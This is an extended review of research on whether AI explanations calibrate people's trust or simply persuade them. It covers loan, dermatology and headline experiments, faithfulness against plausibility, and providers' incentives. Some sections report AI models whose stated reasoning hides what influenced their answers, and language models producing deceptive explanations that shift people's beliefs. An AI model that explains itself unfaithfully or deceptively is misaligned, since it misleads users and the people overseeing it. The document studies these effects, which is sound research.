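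The written explanations still gave the best overall result because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same size, the explanations would give worse results than the prediction alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. An AI that is accurate on average could fall below that level for patients with rare conditions.

Dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, participants did better with written explanations than with heat maps or similar images, especially among explanations the dermatologists considered poor. This suggests that participants were responding to the fluency of the writing as well as to the medical reasons it contained.

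Explanations can also affect which mistakes people make. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 submissions to an innovation challenge at MIT. Some worked without AI, while others saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each submission, either alone or with written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Evaluators were more inclined to go along with the written reasons when these were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria.

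In this version of the research, both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, and the written reasons brought no further improvement. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises a later version, in which recommendations alone improved decisions compared with no AI. The same recommendations with reasons did not, even though evaluators complied more with the explained recommendations.

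Okoone, a technology company, reports in its article *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* that the researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of four human experts. The written reasons led evaluators to reject more submissions that the experts wanted to advance. Okoone also reports that evaluators agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time in both groups that saw its recommendations, compared with 54% in the group that did not. Most of the increase in agreement therefore came from the recommendation itself. The experts' decisions are an imperfect benchmark, because experts can misjudge an unconventional idea and nobody yet knew which submissions would succeed.

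These experiments support the persuasion view's prediction better than the calibration view's. Their results are also in line with a 2022 meta-analysis, cited by Marusich and colleagues, in which explanations often failed to improve decisions beyond what the AI's predictions alone achieved. But Marusich and colleagues also cite an experiment at a public art festival in which explanations did improve people's decisions about picking mushrooms, and they suggest that the effect may depend on the task.

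None of the participants was in the position of someone refused a loan, so the results do not show whether explanations help applicants recognise a mistaken refusal or merely lead them to accept it.

### Explanations that people barely read

An explanation cannot inform people who don't read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered this problem by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, which they had planned as a study of how the presentation of explanations affects trust. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Some saw no explanation, while the others saw which features had influenced the AI, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

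To check whether participants were paying attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling them to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw the instruction did not follow it. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice and explanation before giving their final answer.

The explanations still influenced people. The analysis covered 283 participants in cases where the AI disagreed with their first answer. Compared with no explanation, the text multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 6.5 and the bar chart by about 4.9, although both estimates are very imprecise. The highlights had no significant effect. All three formats conveyed the same kind of information, so the difference must have come largely from how the information looked and how long people engaged with it.

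A reason can persuade people even when it carries no information. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone approach people at a photocopier and ask to go first. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a plain request. Adding "because I'm in a rush" raised this to 94%, but "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well (93%), even though it gave no new information, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. With 20 pages, 24% agreed whether or not they heard the empty reason, compared with 42% who agreed when they heard the real one.

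In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested AI explanations that carry no information, which they called "placebic". Participants reported similar levels of trust in a system whether its explanations were placebic or real. The experiment was small and measured what people said, not whether they followed bad advice. But it means that a rise in trust after an explanation is not enough to show that anyone learned from it. To show that, researchers would need to compare the explanation with an empty one of similar length and style, as medical trials compare a drug with a placebo.

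The photocopier experiment also suggests that people start to pay attention when more is asked of them, since an empty reason stopped working once the favour became a bigger inconvenience. Similarly, participants in Spillner and colleagues' study spent only about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with a first answer that every participant had got right. They had little reason to read the explanation, so the 87% figure probably exaggerates how often people would ignore one that mattered. The researchers came to think that they had hidden the test too well.

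A bank employee might likewise skim an explanation that confirms what they already think. This saves time, but the employee is then unlikely to notice when both they and the model are wrong.

### Explanations that lower trust

Explanations can also make people trust a system less. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. In research on apologies from chatbots that had behaved in a sexist way, more explanation sometimes led to less trust. When a chatbot attributed its behaviour to its training data, participants felt it was making excuses. In other studies, technical explanations overloaded people with detail, or explaining a mistake afterwards failed to restore the lost trust.

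*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* is a position paper that argues for moving away from post-hoc explanations, so its selection of evidence is not neutral. Still, its examples count against a simple version of the persuasion view, in which any explanation makes people more trusting. Providers could still be using explanations to try to win trust, even when the explanations fail to do so.

A loss of trust doesn't always support the calibration view either. Afroogh and colleagues note that detailed explanations can lower trust by alerting users to a system's limitations, which is a failure if the aim was to increase trust but a success if it was to show users when not to trust the system. Such doubts improve calibration only if users apply them to the cases the system handles badly. A bank employee who started to doubt all of a good model's advice might be worse calibrated than before. In the chatbot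 apologies, people objected to what they saw as an evasion of responsibility, which has little to do with how reliable the chatbot was.

### Why stated trust and reliance diverge

People can find an explanation convincing without becoming more likely to agree with the AI's decision. Martens, Hinns and others showed this in 2025 with XAIStories, a method that uses a language model to turn SHAP values and counterfactuals into short narratives. Marusich and colleagues report that general users found the narratives more convincing than the original explanations in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactuals. Narratives based on SHAP also tended to greatly improve users' understanding of the model's reasoning, but they did not affect how often users agreed with the AI.

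A rating of how convincing people find an explanation may measure whether they believe it describes the model correctly, not whether they accept the model's decision. For example, a loan applicant might be convinced that the model rejected her because of her credit score and still think that her credit score is a bad reason to reject her.

In the loan experiment, by contrast, behaviour changed much more than opinion. People with explanations followed the AI's mistakes far more often than those without. A questionnaire by He and colleagues measured three aspects of trust. Participants who had used the dashboard or one of the two menu-driven chatbots rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than those who had received only its advice. But none of the interfaces significantly changed how reliable and competent people considered the AI, or their general trust in it.

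Questionnaire answers and reliance can differ partly because a questionnaire usually asks for an overall opinion of the system after the tasks, while reliance depends on each case and on how sure people are of their own answer.

Another possible reason is that an explanation changes who people feel is responsible. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars cost more or less than $15,000. Everyone received advice from an AI, and about half also saw a SHAP explanation. The AI was 98% accurate in tests, so the researchers altered some of its input data to make it produce clear errors.

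Participants who saw explanations found the AI more transparent, and this had conflicting effects. The direct effect was that they were less likely to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also considered the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with abandoning correct answers more often. There were no comparable effects on how often people used correct advice to fix their own mistakes.

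On this account, the same explanation can help people scrutinise advice and also make them feel they don't need to. A bank employee may follow a well-explained recommendation partly because the model seems to share the blame if the loan goes wrong. Asking employees whether they trust the model might not reveal this. However, Matschak and colleagues controlled only who saw an explanation. They measured perceived transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the tasks, so it is less certain that one of these caused another. For example, people who had often followed the AI might have called it competent to justify having done so.

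### What expertise and difficulty change

People who know a subject can check an explanation against what they know. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to name the skin disease in each image. The experienced physicians benefited from the AI's help whether or not its prediction was correct. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the physicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their clinical judgement, and were more likely than lay participants to use explanations to examine their decisions critically.

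However, the explanations did not make the physicians more accurate. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation added, a difference that was not statistically significant. But DHInsights adds that the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations. The calibration view would predict this benefit, which would not show up in accuracy alone. A doctor who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can order a test or ask a specialist. Among lay participants, written explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

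Expertise alone may not explain the difference between the groups, since they had different tasks. The lay participants chose between two answers and were right about 70% of the time without help. The physicians entered a diagnosis as free text, and their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. Wrong advice can only mislead someone who would otherwise have been right, which was much less often true of the physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, says that the persuasive effect fades sharply with clinical training, "though not completely".

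Other evidence about clinicians is less encouraging. Afroogh and colleagues describe an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when a deliberately biased AI gave them advice and explained its predictions, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but do not necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect. Medical training seems to offer some protection, but how much probably depends on whether the explanation contains anything a doctor can recognise as wrong.

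In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants with no experience of AI who read text explanations could hardly tell when the AI was wrong. They switched to its answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. Those with experience of AI switched 51.1% and 36.9% of the time, a gap of about 14 points instead of 3. But across all the formats, experienced participants were also slightly less likely to accept correct advice, so they may have been more sceptical in general as well as better at judging explanations.

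The difficulty of a case affects whether people read an explanation and whether they can judge it. People who find a case easy already have an answer and may only glance at the explanation. When a case is hard, they have more reason to read the explanation but less knowledge to judge it by. The car-price task was hard, with participants rating its difficulty at 5.78 out of 7. They never learned which of their answers were right, so they had no way to discover that a plausible explanation had misled them.

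People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. In the skin experiments, both lay participants and physicians did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before making their own decision. But Spillner and colleagues found that the longer participants had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to change it when the AI disagreed. The researchers warn that this could also lead people to reject correct advice.

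## Whether a convincing explanation has to be true

Suppose a bank tells half of its refused loan applicants the real reason for the refusal and gives the other half an invented reason that sounds just as good. If both groups trust the bank's credit model equally, their trust must have come from something the two explanations shared, such as fluent wording or a reason people expected. It cannot have come from what the explanations revealed about the model, because the second group learned nothing about it.

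In that case even the first group's trust would be unwarranted in Jacovi, Miller and colleagues' sense, because the bank could make its model worse, invent good reasons for the new mistakes, and keep the same level of trust.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately describes what caused the decision. If a bank tells an applicant that it rejected her because of her income, that explanation is faithful only if her income affected the model's output.

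Plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg also call persuasiveness, is how convincing an explanation makes a prediction seem. An explanation can be plausible even if the prediction is wrong or the explanation is not faithful to how the system made it. Researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people to judge explanations, or by checking whether a system highlights the same words in a text as people do.

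Suppose a credit model relies either on an applicant's credit score or, oddly, on the hour at which she sent her application. The bank's letter could blame either one:

| | Model relied on her credit score | Model relied on the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Letter blames her credit score | Faithful and plausible | Unfaithful but plausible |
| Letter blames the hour | Unfaithful and implausible | Faithful but implausible |

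The applicant gets the same letter in both cells of the top row, so she cannot tell from it which situation she is in. *Artificial agents' explainability to support trust* (Papagni, de Pagter and colleagues, 2022) lists as one of the main limits of explainability that an explanation can be plausible but untruthful.

Even a formally faithful explanation can mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg examine systems that explain decisions about texts by highlighting words. One component selects the words and another makes the prediction from those words alone, so researchers generally accept the highlights as faithful.

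Jacovi and Goldberg imagine such a system judging a film review whose author enjoyed a film about the history of Iran but was disappointed that it was so short. The first component has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews. It therefore classifies the review as negative, but passes on the word "disappointed", which will lead the second component to the same verdict. The user sees "disappointed" highlighted and assumes that the system made an innocent mistake, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have made the verdict positive.

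That example is hypothetical, but Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether highlights carry hidden signals. They trained a separate program to guess a system's decision using only the positions of the highlighted words. On news articles in four categories, it guessed correctly 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 25% by chance. This means that nothing in the systems' design prevented them from using the positions as a code, though it does not prove that they did.

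Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want explanations to be faithful when read the way users will read them. Their alternative system decides from the whole text, then selects some words and checks that these words alone lead to the same decision. The user gets evidence that supports the decision, but not a complete account of it.

### When the explainer wants to convince

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation matches the underlying model as closely as its format allows. A persuasive explanation gives up some accuracy to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or way of thinking.

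Simplifying an explanation counts as persuasion in this sense. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions, and one that closely imitates a credit model might have 40 questions in a row. Cutting it to ten makes it readable but less accurate. Almost any explanation that a loan applicant could read would therefore count as persuasive, so the term is not an accusation here. Herman suggests producing the descriptive version first and adapting it for users in a separate step. The bank could then compare the two versions to see what was lost in the simplification.

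Jacovi and Goldberg are more critical. They see plausibility as something the explainer wants rather than a quality of the explanation. People who ask for an explanation want to understand how the system reached its decision, not to be persuaded that the decision was right, even when it was. Designing a system to be plausible therefore serves an aim that its users do not share.

Whether an explanation is true matters most when the model is wrong. An explanation that shows the bad reasoning lets the user see the mistake, while one that supplies a good reason for a bad decision is closer to a lie. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue. They think users should judge plausibility for themselves once they understand the system's steps, though they do not want explanations to be implausible. For example, an applicant who learns that the bank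 refused her because she applied at three in the morning will rightly find that reason absurd.

The argument leaves out the fact that some people do want reassurance. A nervous patient may ask a doctor to explain a diagnosis mainly to feel confident about it. But an explanation that would sound equally good if the diagnosis were wrong gives the patient no grounds for confidence.

### Why approval ratings reward the convincing explanation

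Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people to rate them. The raters see the decision and the explanation but not the model's actual reasons, so they compare the explanation with the reasons they would expect.

Suppose a developer tests two explanation methods on the credit model that relied on the hour of the application. One correctly identifies the hour as the reason for the decision, while the other attributes the decision to the credit score. Raters prefer the second, so the developer keeps it. Other developers see the good ratings and copy the method, so the unfaithful explanation spreads even if nobody meant to deceive anyone.

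Herman warned in 2017 that users can rate an explanation highly because it agrees with their mistaken expectations. Users understand and trust a model more easily when it matches what they expect. Publication makes the problem worse because researchers imitate the methods with the best scores.

One of Herman's proposals is to state openly how far an explanation bends towards the user's expectations. Simplified to a single loan applicant, the method would look for the explanation that minimises

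(e − m)² + C(e − u)²

where m is the risk of default according to the model, u is the risk the user expects, and e is the risk the explanation implies. C runs from 0 to 1 and represents how firmly users prefer their own judgement. The first term penalises departures from the model, and the second penalises disagreement with the user. The sum is smallest when

e = (m + C × u) / (1 + C).

Suppose the model puts the risk at 60% and a bank employee expects 30%. If C is 0, the explanation implies a risk of 60%, which is faithful to the model. If C is 0.5, it implies 50%, and if C is 1, it implies 45%. As C rises, the explanation moves towards the employee's opinion, although the model has not changed. A designer using the formula can at least see and limit this shift. Approval ratings can cause the same shift without anyone knowing how large it is.

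Researchers still rely on such ratings. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) developed explanations for identifying fake product reviews. They first interviewed ten people about how they recognise fakes. Participants were suspicious of long, polished reviews and of those that kept urging them to buy. The researchers then had a language model classify reviews and give reasons like these. In a further prompt, they told the model to turn its reasons into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language".

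The researchers asked 166 people to compare these explanations with an older method that highlights influential words. On a scale from −2 (the highlighting is much better) to +2 (the written explanation is much better), the average rating was 1.22 for trust and 1.31 for understandability. But the study did not measure faithfulness. Ratings of trust, satisfaction and understandability had correlations of at least 0.95 with each other, so they may mostly reflect how much people liked the explanations overall.

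Naveed and colleagues recognise that judging explanations only by people's preferences could favour fluent stories with no basis in the model. They also point out that a faithful explanation is of little use if nobody understands it, and their participants often found the highlighting arbitrary. They recommend testing whether an explanation fits the model and whether it fits the evidence about the review. The written explanations might have passed both tests, but we can't tell from the ratings.

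### One refusal, several true explanations

Requiring explanations to be faithful still leaves the explainer with choices. This is true even of a model simple enough to write on one line. Suppose a bank adds up points as follows and grants a loan to anyone with at least 79:

points = credit score / 10 + income in thousands − debt in thousands.

An applicant with a credit score of 580, an income of $28,000 and debts of $10,000 gets 58 + 28 − 10 = 76 points, so the bank refuses her. It could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with $3,000 more income. It could just as truthfully say the same of $3,000 less debt, a credit score of 610, or $1,000 more income combined with $2,000 less debt.

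The bank also has a choice about which feature to call most important. SHAP measures each feature's effect against typical values, and somebody has to decide whose values count as typical. With a formula this simple, the SHAP value is just the number of points the applicant gains or loses compared with the average of the chosen group. The averages here are invented:

| Comparison group | Average credit score, income and debt | Credit score | Income | Debt |
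|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 640, $40,000, $8,000 | −6 | −12 | −2 |
| Applicants for similar loans | 660, $32,000, $8,000 | −8 | −4 | −2 |

Her income counts most against her in the first comparison, and her credit score in the second. Both rankings are correct for their own comparison groups. If a bank reports one of them without naming the group, it tells her something true that she can easily misunderstand.

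An explanation of a complicated model can leave out something important and still appear accurate. Suppose a model relies heavily on postcodes, and people in certain postcodes tend to have low incomes. An explanation that mentioned only income could predict most of the model's decisions, and so do well on a test of how closely it reproduces them, without revealing that the model uses postcodes.

Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed in *How do I fool you?* (2020) that post-hoc explanations could mislead experts into trusting an untrustworthy model. Fan, Zhang and Yuan note in *When AI Persuades* (2026) that those explanations followed fixed templates, whereas a language model can adapt its reasoning to each case.

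### "Insincere-by-design"

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP are "insincere-by-design" because they build a second, simpler model to imitate the original model, then present the simpler model's reasons as the original's. They do not mean that an algorithm intends to deceive.

They illustrate this with an imaginary law school that selects students by their undergraduate grades, on a scale up to 4.0, and their LSAT scores. A neural network makes the decisions, and on a graph of grades against scores, the boundary between admission and rejection is a curve. The school explains the curve with a straight line that approximates it. The line and the curve almost coincide for LSAT scores around 165 but are far apart at 175. According to the line, an applicant with a score of 175 needs grades of only about 3.0, but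 the network requires at least 3.4.

LIME would reduce this error by fitting a new line for each applicant. Babic and Cohen think this creates another problem, because two rejected applicants could receive different rules, and each would have been admitted under the other's rule. If the applicants compared their explanations, they would stop trusting the school.

Babic and Cohen compare the method to a court clerk's answer when a prisoner asks why the judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, sees that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives that as the reason, without knowing whether the judge cared about diplomas. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, that would have fitted the decisions equally well.

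The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield holds that a decision needs a legitimate justification, which may differ from the reason that produced it. In her view, a bank could justify refusing a loan with any acceptable reason that fits the data, such as a low credit score or a short work history, but not with the applicant's race.

Babic and Cohen give two replies. The first is that people use explanations to plan, and a reason that did not affect the decision is a poor guide to what they should change. The second is that legitimate reasons can conceal illegitimate ones. They imagine a racist judge who cites lack of remorse to justify harsh sentences, but only when the defendant is Black. Each sentence looks justified on its own, and the discrimination appears only when someone compares many cases. The second reply is strong because a bank that could choose any acceptable reason could hide discrimination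 in the same way.

A defender of post-hoc methods can answer that a simplified account may be true enough for its purpose, much as the ideal gas law is. The straight line gives applicants with LSAT scores around 165 almost exactly the information the curve would. Giving different applicants different explanations is not necessarily insincere either. A doctor can correctly tell one patient to lose weight and another to stop smoking. The school would mislead applicants only if it presented a line that holds for one of them as its rule for everyone.

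The comparison with the clerk also somewhat understates what LIME does. The clerk only looks at decisions the judge has already made, while LIME tests the model on altered applications, as if the clerk could ask the judge to decide the same case again with a diploma added. These tests provide some evidence of what influences the model, though less if the altered applications are unrealistic. The evidence for counterfactuals is stronger, since the bank can check them against the model.

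How accurate an explanation has to be depends on what the person will do with it. "A higher credit score would help" can be true even when the explanation only roughly approximates the model, but "You need a score of 610" requires much more precision. The bank should try that score in the model before sending the letter, because without a check it is only guessing that the explanation is accurate enough.

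Babic and Cohen prefer models simple enough to need no second model to explain them. Such models can be less accurate: in their invented data on 150 students, a simple linear model makes nine mistakes and the neural network six. They tentatively accept banning opaque models for some decisions that involve democratic freedoms or procedural justice, but do not want the law to require simple models everywhere.

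### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can give reasons for its own answers as well as for another model's decisions. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that the reasons a model gives for its own answers are not really explanations. A language model writes by predicting one piece of text after another. When a user asks why it gave an answer, it predicts new text to suit that question, without access to the training data, internal settings or calculations that led to the answer. Sarkar concludes that the model's account cannot reflect them, even if the user asks for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt.

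Sarkar calls such accounts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. In his best-known example, lawyers in New York submitted a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. To check one of the cases, they had asked ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that they could find it in legal databases. ChatGPT generated this reply the same way it had generated the false citations, so the reply was not evidence that the case existed.

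He still thinks exoplanations can be useful if the software presents them honestly. A chatbot could warn users that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer. Links to sources are better, because users can check them without relying on the model.

Sarkar's argument is less convincing for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each new piece of text depends on the text before it, so the written reasoning can affect the answer, although it can still omit other factors that influenced the answer.

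Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is true by planting an influence on its answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues added biases to prompts. The biases changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

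*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar test on reasoning models, which added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages may no longer be typical. The test is better at exposing unfaithful reasoning than at confirming faithful reasoning, because a model that mentions the hint may leave out other influences.

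An explanation can be correct about its subject even if it does not describe how the model reached its answer. Kunz and Kuhlmann give the example of explaining why 12 divided by 4 is 3 by cutting a pizza into 12 slices and sharing it among four people. The answer was not calculated this way, but the explanation helps a child understand division.

Kunz and Kuhlmann had three raters examine GPT-4's responses to 200 instructions. At least two raters found an explanation in 137 responses, and a majority never judged any of these explanations misleading. An explanation counted as misleading if, for example, it argued for a wrong answer. The result is therefore reassuring about GPT-4's accuracy on those instructions, but does not show whether the explanations were faithful.

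### Persuasive reasons for false claims

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an explanation supports a wrong answer. In their randomised trial, 589 participants each rated 20 true and false news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI then gave them feedback, which was sometimes deliberately wrong, and they could change their rating. Some participants saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason for it.

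An earlier version of the research, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), describes how the researchers produced the reasons. For each headline, they had the language model GPT-3 complete both "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because...", which gave one honest and one deceptive completion. They then selected the best results.

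Wrong labels alone increased belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and reduced belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Deceptive explanations had a smaller but still considerable effect, increasing belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and reducing belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. They suggest that deceptive explanations may benefit from novelty and emotional content, as fake news does. The rating scale may be a simpler reason, since someone who already gives a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one. The researchers had not planned to compare deceptive and honest explanations, so this result is weaker evidence than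 their comparison between labels with and without explanations.

Participants' belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when deceptive explanations were logically invalid than when they were valid (p = 0.02). For true headlines the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). An explanation is logically valid if its truth would guarantee the truth of the conclusion. In a parallel test with trivia questions, the AI gave a valid argument that an aeroplane's black box is not black, on the grounds that it is bright orange. It would be invalid to conclude that a television network plans to expand from the fact that it has supported a politician.

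So how persuasive an explanation is depends partly on its content, not only on whether it gives a reason. But people who can tell that a reason doesn't support a conclusion may still not notice that the reason is false, because a valid argument can rest on an invented fact.

Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better at resisting deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation. The researchers did not test what these people knew, so the result may reflect overconfidence more than knowledge.

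MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) cautions that its experiment took place in a controlled online setting with mostly English-speaking US citizens. GPT-3 is also a very old model, and current ones write much more fluently. In a newer experiment with more than 200 participants, Fan and colleagues found that people reported almost the same trust in misleading explanations of wrong answers as in ordinary explanations.

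A reader can check a headline against other reports. A refused loan applicant can check whether the bank has her income right and whether its reasoning makes sense, but she cannot tell from the bank's letter whether her income affected the decision. To find out, someone with access to the model has to change the income, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the decision changes.

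## What providers gain from explanations, and what the law requires

A refused applicant cannot check the bank's explanation against its model, so how far she should rely on that explanation depends partly on what the bank gains by giving it.

Martens and colleagues list five purposes of explanation. The closest to persuasion is getting people to accept and adopt a system. Another is justifying individual decisions, which may keep customers satisfied or fulfil an ethical duty. The remaining purposes, such as improving a model, require accurate explanations, because developers will not find a model's faults if the explanations make it look better than it is. A bank may therefore want one kind of explanation for its developers and another for the applicants it rejects.

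### When the bank and the applicant want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations from adversarial ones. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want accurate diagnoses, so the company gains by giving the doctors helpful explanations. A bank that refuses a loan is in an adversarial situation, because the applicant may use its explanation to argue that the decision was discriminatory. The bank therefore has a reason to choose an explanation that is hard to contest.

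"Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts" argues that explanations produced after a decision cannot do what lawmakers want when the provider and the person receiving the explanation have opposing interests. Lawmakers hope that explanations will build trust and let people contest decisions or do better next time, which requires the explanations to be true. But a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, only many defensible ways of summarising how it got there. A bank that uses such a model picks the summary, and nobody outside the bank can show that it should have picked another.

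Even a one-line scoring formula allows several true explanations of a refusal, and Bordt and colleagues found far more with realistic models. On a public dataset of German loan applicants, a common type of model allowed more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

The bank also chooses the model. In a test on medical data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP values could be quite different even when they agreed about a patient. In another test, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for a second model that had made the same decision about the same person. A bank with two equally accurate models could therefore choose the one with the more convenient explanations, without tampering with either.

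Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant but would have approved her if either she had earned $3,000 more or she had been a man. The bank tells her only about the income, she finds a better-paid job, and her next application succeeds. The explanation has helped her get a loan, but the bank has withheld the fact she needed for a discrimination complaint.

This example suggests that Bordt and colleagues' conclusion is too broad. An explanation that suits the bank can still show an applicant how to succeed next time, provided it is true. Their argument is much stronger when she wants to contest the decision, because she needs information that the bank would rather withhold.

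Bordt and colleagues also consider why explanations build trust between people. Someone who regularly asks a colleague for reasons can check them over time, and a colleague who gives false ones loses that person's trust. A refused applicant may get only one explanation from the bank, which then has less to lose by misleading her. However, the bank sends explanations to thousands of people, who can compare them or show them to a journalist, so it could still lose their trust by misleading them.

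In their view, an independent inspector would not solve the problem with the explanations. To check whether an explanation reflects the model, the inspector must run applications through the model. But an inspector who can do that may as well test the model directly, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. This is a good reason for regulators to test models, but it does not make explanations useless to applicants, who have no such access. An odd explanation may also prompt someone to call in an inspector.

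### Keeping the explanation that draws the fewest complaints

John-Mathews (2021), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, argues that when a company tests several explanations on users and keeps the one they like best, it can end up with one that hides discrimination, even if nobody at the company wanted to hide it.

In his June 2020 experiment, he asked 800 people to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. The application details came from a real woman in the German credit data, whose application the model would have accepted if she had been a man. The model used the applicant's sex for only half of the participants. Within each half, some people received no explanation, and others saw a table showing how the bank awarded points, a chart of SHAP values, or two counterfactuals. The table below shows how many people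 who received explanations wrote critical comments about the decision.

| Explanation | Critical comments when the model used the applicant's sex | Critical comments when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Table of points | 51% | 35% |
| SHAP values | 55% | 44% |
| Counterfactuals | 38% | 39% |

People who saw the counterfactuals were no more critical of the sexist decision than of the other one. When the model used the applicant's sex, 55% of people given no explanation criticised the decision. The counterfactuals were the only explanation that significantly reduced this figure (p = .016). Fewer people also wanted to contest the decision when they saw counterfactuals than when they got no explanation (37% against 58%), though this difference was not statistically significant. A company that wanted fewer complaints would therefore choose the counterfactuals.

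The result depends heavily on which counterfactuals John-Mathews used. They covered only the amount and duration of the loan, because an applicant can't change her sex. Participants therefore read the same text whether or not the model was sexist. "We would have accepted you if you were a man" is also a counterfactual, and would probably have drawn many more complaints. So the experiment shows more about the effect of leaving out some counterfactuals than about counterfactuals in general. The table of points was not an ideal comparison either. It gave men 39 points and women 37, but the applicant scored 201 and needed more than 210, so by those figures the bank would have refused a man too.

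How well an explanation exposed the sexism also depended on the reader's education. Excluding the groups that saw counterfactuals, 62% of people with higher education criticised the sexist decision, compared with 46% for the other one. Among people without higher education, the figures were 40% and 31%, a difference that could have been due to chance. John-Mathews inferred which explanations companies would choose from what would reduce complaints, and did not observe any company making that choice.

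### Dark patterns and pitfalls

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for an interface carefully designed to trick users into doing things. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019) apply the idea to explanations in *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*. They point out that explanations cost money to produce and can damage a company's reputation or help its competitors, so a company that has to provide them may look for ways to limit the harm or make a profit.

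Chromik and colleagues imagine ways a provider could hide or misuse explanations. A financial adviser app could hide them by default and tell users that this keeps the screen uncluttered. A company could bury an explanation under several links, or make it so long and technical that people give up. It could say that a recommendation is based on "factors such as" a few harmless ones and leave out a sensitive one, like the user's relationship status. An online shop could use its explanation of one product to advertise others, or withhold the explanation until the customer has placed an order.

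Many of these tricks stop people from reading the explanation, or use it to sell something else, rather than persuading anyone that the system is trustworthy. If companies behave like this, the persuasion view is wrong about them, but that doesn't support the calibration view. Chromik and colleagues expect that a simple legal duty to explain could make the problem worse, as happened with cookie settings on many websites.

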